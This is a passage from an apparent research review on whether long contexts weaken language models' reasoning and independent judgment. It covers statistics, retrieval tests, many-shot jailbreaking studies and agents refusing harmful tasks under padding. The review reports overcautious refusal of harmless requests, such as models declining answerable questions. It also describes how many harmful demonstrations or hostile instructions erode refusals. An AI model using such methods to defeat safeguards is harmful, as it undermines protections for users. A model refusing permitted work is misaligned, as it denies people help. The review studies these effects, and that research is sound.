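1.96 × √( [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *n* )

The margin for the length effect is 1.96 × √( (0.09 + 0.1344) / 200 ), or about 6.6 points. The interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, so the results are consistent with no length effect and also with a fall of 12 points. The content effect has a margin of 8.4 points and is still clearly above zero.

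Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. If the true length effect is 6 points, 200 trials per cell will detect it only about 43 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect. With *d* = 0.06, this comes to about 490 trials per cell. Halving the effect would roughly quadruple the number.

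The summary condition removes nearly all of the length, yet the model still keeps its answer 20 points less often than with no added text. Most of the fall therefore comes from the content, at least as the summary presents it. If length and content acted separately, the full conversation should lower the rate at which the model keeps its answer by about 20 + 6 = 26 points, and the observed fall is 28. The remaining 2 points are the interaction, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so this experiment provides almost no information about it. Detecting an interaction that small would take about 13,000 trials per cell.

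These calculations assume independent trials. If the 200 trials are 20 questions asked ten times each, they provide less information about questions in general than 200 different questions would, and the true margins are probably wider. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, which analyzes 1,348 responses to 68 questions, warns against treating repeated responses as independent and uses a statistical model that allows for differences between questions. Using the same questions in every cell is still a good idea, because each question can then be compared with itself across cells.

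### Other explanations for a fall

A model may fail because it has become less able, with no change in its judgment. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third with 200,000 random tokens in its context. Its score on harmless versions of the tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 percent, so the lower score on harmful tasks may reflect lost ability rather than growing caution. The equivalent check in the worked example would be to ask the questions in all four contexts without any pressure from the user.

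Broken outputs cause a related problem. Suppose that in 200 trials a model keeps its answer 128 times, gives way 32 times and produces gibberish 40 times. If the researcher drops the gibberish, the model kept its answer in 80 percent of trials. If she counts gibberish as giving way, the figure is 64 percent. Either choice is defensible, but a long context often produces more gibberish, so the choice can create an apparent length effect or hide a real one. It is best to report the three outcomes separately.

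A study's results can depend on how it treats incoherent output. Jain and colleagues excluded contexts that made Llama 4 Scout respond with nonsense, which removed 55 percent of the synthetic contexts and 38 percent of the users' own. The 15 percent rise in that model's agreement after synthetic chats therefore comes from fewer than half of the contexts. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts from safety classifiers as wrong, and for one classifier these made up almost 40 percent of outputs at the greatest length. Refusals need the same care, since a model may decline a task because it has misread it. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they counted.

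Adding 50,000 tokens to a context also moves the request farther from the start, the end, or both. Hadeliya and colleagues found that, in the two models they compared, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. A study with padding in only one place therefore cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of position. Researchers can separate the two by varying the position at each length, as Liu did by placing the evidence at random depths.

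Many studies use another language model as a judge to score the replies. Jain and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the majority view of three people 81.5 percent of the time. If a judge mislabels 18.5 percent of replies at random in every condition, a true difference of 22 points shrinks to about 14. Errors that differ between conditions are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. A long context might make replies longer, for example, and a judge might give longer replies higher scores. Ding and colleagues found that the average results from five judges differed even in sign. A judge that reads the whole context might also be affected by its length. In *DelusionEval* the judge's input included the preceding messages as well as the reply, whereas Hadeliya and colleagues had their judges ignore the padding.

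Finally, a model's answers vary when a researcher repeats the same prompt. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and a temperature of 0 should remove nearly all of it. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and, in each of 60 conversations, ran the replacement with the largest effect twice more. Only 43 of the 60 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

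This variation can mislead when researchers select conversations for their harmful replies. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that contained such replies, most of them by GPT-4o. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour in 86.2 percent of cases, but when GPT-4o replied to the same messages again, the figure was 50.3 percent. A researcher who had edited the contexts first might have credited the edit with the improvement. The proper baseline is therefore a fresh run of the unedited conversation. Li and colleagues added this control for 40 conversations, and replacing a single earlier reply still improved scores by an average of 0.085.

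### A checklist for reading these studies

- Is there a filler condition of the same length as the real text, or only a short context and a long one?
- Did the researchers try more than one kind of filler, and what might each have suggested to the model?
- Did they match lengths in the tested model's own tokens?
- Did the important text stay in the same place, or did they vary its position separately?
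- Could the model still do a harmless or pressure-free version of the task in the same context?
- How many outputs were broken, and how did the researchers count them?
- Who or what scored the replies, and how often did people agree with the scores?
- Did the researchers rerun the unedited condition, and how many different questions did they use?
- If they found no length effect, how large an effect could they have missed?

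## Do long inputs impair reasoning even when nothing distracts?

Researchers first explained poor performance on long inputs as a failure to find the right passage. Greg Kamradt's popular 2023 test measures whether a model can answer a question about a single sentence (the "needle") placed in a long, unrelated document (the "haystack"). The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. If failing to find the right passage were the only problem, a model that always found it would do as well on a long input as on a short one.

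Models have since become very good at finding things in long inputs. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested a needle at 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. A harder test, MRCR, fills a long conversation with near-identical requests and asks the model to retrieve one of them, such as the third. With eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent in the same ranges. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context* gives scores at a million tokens for three older models: 78.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 25.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

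Models are further from solving tests that need several steps of reasoning. In GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of connections between points. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens on the part called Parents, but only 79.4 when it had to trace connections outward step by step. At 256,000 tokens, it had scored 91.1 on the tracing task. The drop may not be due to length, because a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger network to search, as Hong and colleagues point out.

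Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a more practical test, in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden checks, in runs of up to a million tokens. This shows that a model can do good work in a very long context, but because the tasks have no short version, it doesn't show whether the model would have reasoned better with less text.

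### Reasoning with the evidence in hand

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the problem the same and changed only the input's length. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The evidence was in one block at the start, where models find it most easily. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

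In the simplest of the four tasks, called variable summation, the model read the values of 50 variables and added up three of them. The other tasks came from standard tests: school mathematics problems with worked steps included, exam questions with four options, and 164 short programming problems. The first filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham, unrelated to the problems. The researchers tested two small open models with this filler, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

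| Model and task | Correct, no filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Exact copies at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama, programming | 57.3% | 37.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
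| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6% | 43.4% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 84.6% |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The most striking case is Mistral on the sums. With 30,000 tokens of filler, it copied the problem perfectly 99 percent of the time but got only 2 percent of the answers right. Llama's result on the exam questions is nearly as clear. Its copying did not get worse, but its accuracy fell to 39 percent, where guessing would give about 25. Mistral's accuracy on the exam questions had already fallen by 16.9 points at 15,000 tokens, while its copying was still intact. At 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its 32,000-token window, its copying dropped too, by 28.9 points.

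Du and colleagues summarise their results as drops of 13.9 to 85 percent across five models. Both figures are percentage points, and both come from this first version of the test, which only the two small models took. Mistral lost 13.9 points on exam questions at 7,500 tokens, and Llama lost 85 points on sums at 30,000 tokens. Llama's losses in mathematics, 5.4 to 12.3 points, fall below the reported range.

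### Taking away the distraction

Irrelevant essays are still prose and might distract a model, so the researchers tried three other arrangements. In the first, they replaced the essays with whitespace. In the second, they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it while still counting its positions. In the third, they put the whitespace first, so that the evidence came right before the question. The table gives the loss in percentage points at 30,000 tokens.

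| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
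| Mistral, exam questions | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Average | 41 | 24 | 26 | 14 |

Whitespace has no meaning that could distract a model. With whitespace in place of the essays, the average loss fell from 41 points to 24, so a substantial part of the harm from the essays came from their content, even though it was irrelevant to the problems. The remaining loss was still large. In one example with 25,000 blank tokens, a model correctly worked out that a variable called x2 equals 100, then wrote three steps later that it could not finish because it did not have the value of x2.

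The masked version is the most important because the model cannot attend to the filler, so the filler cannot dilute its attention. The model attends to the same words as in the short problem, and the only difference is that the evidence and the question are 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy still fell in all eight cases. Long distances alone can therefore impair reasoning in these two models, presumably through their position encodings.

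However, users never encounter an empty gap of 30,000 positions, and such a gap can do more harm than visible filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked filler and 31.7 with visible whitespace. The masked result is therefore good evidence about mechanism but a poor estimate of how much harm length does in practice.

Putting the whitespace first removes the distance between evidence and question. This reduced the average loss to 14 points, which suggests that distance caused much of the damage in the whitespace version, though hardly any of it on Llama's exam questions. The remaining loss could come from dilution by the blanks, or long runs of blanks could be harmful in themselves. The second explanation fits the *Length Is Cheap* experiments, where whitespace also did far more damage than neutral text. Du and colleagues did not test ordinary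 prose in this position, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Each version removes only one of the causes. Masking the filler leaves the long distance, and putting whitespace at the start leaves extra tokens that draw attention. An experimenter could mask the filler and put it first, but because rotary encodings depend only on the distances between tokens, the answer would be almost the same as for the short problem. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two separate causes, long distances and extra tokens competing for attention. Both count as length effects here because both can occur even when the filler is meaningless.

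### Larger models lost less

Du and colleagues also gave the whitespace version to three commercial models. At 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1.0 point on exam questions, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on the sums, 3.9 points on exam questions and 1.8 on programming, but gained 6.2 on mathematics. Most of these changes are too small to draw conclusions from. With 164 programming problems, the margin of error on a difference like GPT-4o's 3.1 points is about 10 points, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

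The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet (labelled Claude 3.5 in one table). It lost 6.0 points in mathematics but 67.6 on exam questions, where its score fell to 14.6 percent. That is well below chance, so Claude was probably failing to name an option, perhaps because it treated the blanks as a broken document. This would be a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence of impaired reasoning. The researchers also did not test whether the commercial models could still copy the evidence, because these models sometimes refuse to recite text when the input is long.

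The large effects come from two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both now more than two years old. For bigger models, the same experiment found modest losses at 30,000 tokens, about 3 percent of a current context window. The 85-point drop may therefore not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. But near-perfect retrieval scores don't show that the problem has gone, because Mistral had the problem despite near-perfect copying.

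### A wider but looser test

*Context Rot* tests more models on longer inputs, but with less control over what the inputs contain. Hong and colleagues wrote it at Chroma, which sells retrieval software that picks out relevant passages to shorten a model's input. Chroma therefore benefits if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly, but it published its code, so anyone can repeat the tests.

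The report covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, and performance fell with length in every experiment. In the needle tests, the question and the needle stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. Accuracy fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. The better models could answer the questions in short inputs, so the questions themselves were not too hard. Dilution would produce this pattern, because a weakly matching needle has a smaller lead over the other tokens.

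The text around the needle also affected performance. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences, which changed neither the words nor the length. Hong and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay. They offer no firm explanation. At a minimum, a haystack of coherent essays overstates the effect of length alone.

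In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, even when it could reason at length before answering. But the full history also contains passages that look relevant but aren't, and the models had to search it for the ones they needed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

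The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer. When asked how many days had passed between attending a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history gave no dates, although it did. GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, especially when the haystack contained sentences similar to the needle.

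Another task asked models to copy a text that repeated a single word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55 percent of the time with a stock apology, typically when the text was about 2,500 words or longer. This looks like a small lapse of judgment toward too much caution, caused by length, since the request is no more dangerous at 2,500 words than at 25. However, the model may have been reacting to the repetition, because a page of nothing but "apple" is odd.

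### Telling a mistake from deference

Weaker reasoning matters for independence of judgment because a model has to work out the right answer before it can detect a user's error. Suppose a user pastes in a long set of accounts and says the total is 150, when it is 146. A model that can no longer add the figures reliably may accept 150. This looks like sycophancy, but the model might have made the same mistake if the user had suggested nothing. Accepting 150 is deference only if the model would have answered correctly in the same context without the user's suggestion.

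Neither Du and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues had a user argue for a wrong answer, so their experiments measure only the first kind of failure. Telling the two apart requires asking each question in two ways at each length, once neutrally and once after the user has asserted a particular wrong answer, *W*. Deference at length *L* is then

*D*(*L*) = *P*(*W* | user asserts *W*, *L*) − *P*(*W* | neutral question, *L*)

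Subtracting the second term removes the cases where the model would have chosen *W* anyway. The invented figures below are for questions with four options.

| Context | Correct, neutral | Chooses *W*, neutral | Chooses *W* after user asserts it | *D*(*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 91% | 3% | 13% | 10 points |
| Long filler, worse reasoning only | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Long filler, more deference only | 91% | 3% | 33% | 30 points |

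In the second row, the model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time, up from 13 percent in the short context, and the whole increase comes from ordinary mistakes. In the third row, the model reasons as well as it does in the short context but gives way to the user three times as often. A study that recorded only how often the model agreed with a mistaken user would report weaker independence of judgment in both rows.

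Anthropic's system card separates asserting a known falsehood from answering a factual question wrongly, though it doesn't vary context length. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it could identify as false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions, it abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Those results depend on the model's knowledge and how readily it answers when uncertain.

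Even a rise in *D*(*L*) would need one more check, because a model that is less sure of its own calculation has some reason to give more weight to what the user says. The researcher can add harder questions in a short context, chosen so that the model gets 70 percent of them right without pressure, matching its accuracy in the long context. If the model defers equally in both, length is increasing deference only by weakening reasoning. If it defers more in the long context, something besides weaker reasoning is increasing its deference.

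## Is the effect of many examples an effect of length?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after a list of English words with their French translations, it will translate the next English word without being told to. More examples often help. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that eleven open models all got steadily better at classification as the number of examples grew, although the trend was less predictable in science and symbolic reasoning.

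Every added example also makes the context longer. When examples teach a model to translate into French, the improvement clearly comes from their content, but the cause is harder to identify when the examples show an assistant behaving badly. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported that models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after reading many examples of an assistant complying with them. With Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were vulnerable too. These models are now long out of date, but the result is still the best-known evidence that long contexts can undo safety training.

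### A power law in the number of examples

Anil and colleagues measured the effect through the loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. A lower loss means a more probable answer. On average, the loss of a harmful answer followed a power law:

loss = *C* · *n*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls, and *K* is the lower limit the loss approaches.

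As a harmless example of the law, suppose a model learns an invented code for place names from the examples in its prompt, with α = 0.3 and *K* = 0. Going from 8 examples to 256 multiplies the loss by (256/8)<sup>−0.3</sup> = 32<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 0.35. If the loss is 4 with 8 examples, the model gives the right code a probability of about 2 percent. With 256 examples, the loss falls to 1.4 and the probability rises to about 24 percent. Each doubling of the number of examples cuts the loss by 19 percent, so examples 129 to 256 reduce it by only the same proportion as examples 9 to 16.

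Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tests of logic, trivia and common sense. They took this as some evidence that ordinary in-context learning also causes the weakened refusals.

The curve cannot show whether the effect comes from the number of examples or the number of tokens. If each example has about *b* tokens, *n* examples make a context of *L* = *n* · *b* tokens, and *C* · *n*<sup>−α</sup> equals (*C* · *b*<sup>α</sup>) · *L*<sup>−α</sup>. This is a power law in tokens with the same exponent, so it fits the data equally well.

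### Similar length, different content

Comparisons between contexts of similar length suggest that the effect comes from content. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, the effect depended on which subjects the examples covered, even when the number of examples stayed the same. Adding warnings to a prompt with 205 harmful examples cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 61 to 2 percent, even though they made the context slightly longer.

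Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how two small models internally represented one fixed harmful request as the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. The representation moved step by step from the region of harmful requests toward the region of harmless ones. Adding a single example of a refusal largely restored the models' refusals even though it made the text longer, which suggests that the amount of text was not the cause.

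The best-controlled comparison comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They studied a related effect, in which examples of bad advice on one subject lead a model to give bad answers on unrelated subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro read either eight pieces of reckless financial advice, about 270 words in total, or eight pieces of sound advice, each matched in length to within two words. When the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue, the model gave misaligned answers to 54.3 percent of unrelated questions after the reckless advice and to none after the sound advice. It also gave no misaligned answers when the prompt presented the reckless advice as reference material. The effect depended on both the content of the advice and its apparent purpose, and it did not require a long context.

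Results on harmless tasks are much the same. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that very many examples help mainly because the model has more relevant ones to draw on. A short context with well-chosen examples did nearly as well as a very long one, though never better.

So the effect of many examples is mainly an effect of content. Longer prompts here contain more demonstrations, and each one gives the model more evidence of how this assistant behaves. A very long context could still make a model more susceptible to the same examples, but the power law is not evidence that it does.

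### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised *C* but left the exponent almost unchanged. Training on examples of the attack itself gave the same result. In both cases the model started out safer, but adding examples weakened its safety at the same rate as before. If the exponent is 0.3 and the loss has no floor, doubling *C* means that it takes about ten times as many examples (2<sup>1/0.3</sup>) to bring the loss down to a given level. This protects a model more when its context window is short than when it holds a million tokens.

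Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond properly after long runs of bad examples, and the curve became much flatter, in some tests completely flat. The model could still learn from harmless examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. The two results may disagree because of the length of the training material. Anil and colleagues trained on runs of up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of 8 to 65 and tested on up to 48, so their flat curve covers only lengths that were also covered in training.

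Meta also reported success in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describing a targeted method as "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks", even with 256 examples. Yet in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 8B remained vulnerable. They fitted a law in which each example is evidence about which task the model faces. Instruction training had lowered the model's initial probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability still rose to its maximum. A power law fitted the data about as well, so the fit does not prove that models reason this way.

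Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of given answers, which can rise greatly without changing what a model does. With an exponent of 0.3, going from 8 to 256 examples would reduce a loss of 20 to about 7. The probability of that answer would rise from 2 in a billion to about 1 in 1,200, and a user would still almost never see it. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's loss fell steadily as examples accumulated, while its rate of harmful replies stayed close to zero across most of the range.

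Some recent models seem to resist bad examples altogether, at least in the test that Liu and colleagues used. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, though with only 32 replies per condition, the true rate could be up to about 9 percent. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect shrank with more examples, which is the opposite of what the power law predicts. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 41 percent with two examples of reckless financial advice to 8 percent with 64, as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples could be responsible for the decline.

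### The case for length

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, argued that context length predicts failures better than the number, topic or harmfulness of the examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024 with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The models sometimes gave harmful replies after harmless or even meaningless text. If they are right, many-shot jailbreaking is largely an effect of length.

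The paper's best evidence comes from holding length fixed while changing the number of examples. At about 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful replies to 88 percent of requests after 128 long examples, 85 percent after 512 medium ones and 80 percent after 2,048 short ones. Sixteen times as many examples should have made in-context learning much stronger, but the rate of harmful replies did not rise.

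The same comparison at about 8,000 tokens gave a different result. The model failed on 6 percent of requests after 8 examples, 2 percent after 32 and 68 percent after 128. Length cannot explain any of this difference, because it was about the same each time. The number of examples may not be the whole explanation, since their wording also differed. If length ever overrides the number of examples, then, it does so only near the top of the range of lengths.

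Those tests also included an instruction hostile to the model's safety rules. When the researchers ran the harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, most models refused nearly everything until the context was almost full. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

| Model | No examples | 128 examples (32,000 tokens) | 256 examples (64,000 tokens) | 512 examples (128,000 tokens) |
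|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |

Two models failed on most requests at the maximum length, while two others never failed when any examples were present. If length alone were sufficient, Llama-3.1-8B should have failed at 128,000 tokens, but it did not. The number of examples also rises with length in this table, so the content of the examples, rather than length, could explain even the 92 percent.

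With the hostile instruction, the failure rate rose, fell and rose again. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 3 percent with no examples, 49 percent with two, zero with sixteen and 85 percent with 512. The model became safer between two and sixteen examples, even though the context grew from about 500 tokens to 4,000. Dilution might explain this, since it can weaken a hostile instruction as well as a protective one. Even with no added text, a second hostile instruction led Qwen2.5-7B to fail on 97 percent of requests.

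### Content at the same length

The study's detailed results also fit poorly with the claim that content matters little. With the hostile instruction and about 128,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-70B's failure rate ranged from 15 to 100 percent depending on the text, and Qwen2.5-7B's ranged from 4 to 96 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 31 percent of requests after 512 varied harmful examples, but on less than 1 percent after the same number of repeated ones. With no examples it failed on 14 percent, so a long repetitive context made it safer than no added context.

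Kim and colleagues showed that harmless examples often did more damage than harmful ones in the Llama models. This may be because Meta had specifically trained these models to resist runs of harmful examples. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction training. In that version harmful examples did more damage than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict, but instruction training reversed the order.

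Of all the evidence, the sharp rise near the maximum length looks most like a length effect. But that maximum, 128,000 tokens, was also the limit of the models' context windows, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of nearing the limit. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near the end of their windows and therefore discarded the last tenth of the data. Kim and colleagues did not report how well the models could still carry out harmless requests near the limit, and their automatic judge classed each reply only as safe or unsafe, with no category for broken output.

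Each percentage also rests on only 50 requests, chosen because models had refused them without any examples. For percentages near 50, the margin of error is about 14 points. Running each test five times hardly reduces it, because the requests stayed the same. The jump from 4 to 78 percent in Llama-3.1-70B is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

These objections do not refute the narrower claim that, in some open models of 2024, a nearly full context window made refusals much less reliable when the context also contained harmful examples or a hostile instruction. In that case, length would make hostile material more effective but would not be enough by itself to weaken refusals. The main experiments never paired the ordinary instruction with long, harmless text, so they did not test the effect of length alone.

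## Does irrelevant text change whether a model refuses or notices harm?

The many-shot experiments mixed length with harmful examples or hostile instructions. A cleaner test puts a harmful request next to irrelevant text, such as random words or a chapter of a novel. This text gives a model no reason to comply and no new reason to refuse, so either more or fewer refusals would be a failure of independent judgment. To refuse, a model has to notice that a request is harmful and then decline it, and irrelevant text could interfere with either step. It could also leave the model unable to respond usefully to any request.

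### Agents that refuse more and agents that refuse less

Hadeliya and colleagues took their tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives a model simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account, and asks it to complete multi-step tasks. They used the easiest version of 44 harmful tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that a model would seldom fail for lack of skill when the prompt had no padding. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the model completed, and another language model to judge whether it had refused. In the main experiment, the random tokens came after the task.

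| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
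| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 |

The paper contradicts itself on xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Its abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10 percent with 200,000 tokens of padding, but its results section says the rate halved, which would put it at about 40 percent. The difference matters because a model that refuses only 10 percent of the time has almost stopped refusing. Until the researchers correct one of the figures, the safe reading is that Grok's refusal rate fell by at least half.

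With 44 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-4.1-nano's rise is about 16 points, so chance does not explain its 35-point increase. The models therefore moved in opposite directions, which we would not expect if length simply eroded safety training.

### Judgment or breakdown?

A higher refusal rate shows more caution only if the model still accepts harmless tasks. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of harmful tasks and no harmless ones without padding, but 40 percent of harmful tasks and 35 percent of harmless ones with it. The gap is 5 points both times, so the model has become no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. If it still refused no harmless tasks with padding, the gap would grow to 40 points, and the model would be more cautious in a useful sense.

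GPT-4.1-nano's results look more like a breakdown in performance than growing caution. Its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range of context lengths in which its refusals rose. At 800,000 tokens it refused less often than at 200,000 but also completed less, and its scores on harmful and harmless tasks were about the same. Growing caution should have widened the gap between those two scores.

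Grok's falling refusal rate is also hard to read as a growing willingness to do harm. Its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens it could not complete even harmless tasks, so many of its replies must have been neither refusals nor competent work. An operator who looked only at refusals would mistake an agent that had mostly stopped working for a dangerous one.

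Hadeliya and colleagues did find one sign that long padding may weaken detection of harm. Agents usually refused as soon as they had read a harmful task, but in a small percentage of refusals they had already used a tool. Long padding raised the proportion of these late refusals, especially in Grok. An agent that searches for a target's details before refusing to write a threatening message has noticed the harm later than it should have. But late refusals could also occur because a task begins with an innocent step.

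Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed signs of becoming more compliant in a way that lost ability cannot explain. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks, but this change reversed near the end of its context window. GPT-5's refusals stayed steady, but without results on harmless tasks at the same lengths, we can't tell whether it was still judging the tasks or declining everything.

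### Declining harmless questions

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how often models decline harmless questions. A program generated an encyclopedia of an invented universe, with up to 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and five models answered questions about it. Some questions contained a false figure that the models were supposed to correct. For example, a question might ask whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the encyclopedia gave 412,000.

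Models declined to answer more often as the encyclopedia text grew longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined at about 2,000 tokens, but declined 70 percent of the time at 64,000 and 90 percent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose unevenly from 15 percent at 2,000 tokens to 79 percent at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below 5 percent up to 128,000 tokens, then reached 35 percent at 256,000 and 25 percent at 512,000. The rise also appeared on a fixed set of 20 questions that Eliav repeated at every length, so harder questions do not explain it.

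These replies would raise a refusal rate if a careless judge counted them, although they have nothing to do with safety. In one of the four formats Eliav tried, three out of four of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to plain factual questions at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information, which suggests that it could not find the entry. Failure to find the entry cannot fully explain Haiku's replies, though. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 82 to 87 percent of plain questions correctly in three of the formats, while declining nine out of ten questions with a false figure, and both kinds of question require the same search. In a long context, Haiku apparently became reluctant to rule on a user's claim that it could often have checked.

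This is a loss of independent judgment in the sense used here, because the encyclopedia supported a definite answer and the model did not give it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the added text was thousands of similar entries, the kind of content that competes most for the model's attention, and Eliav did not test unrelated prose of the same length.

### Random words, unrelated documents and relevant ones

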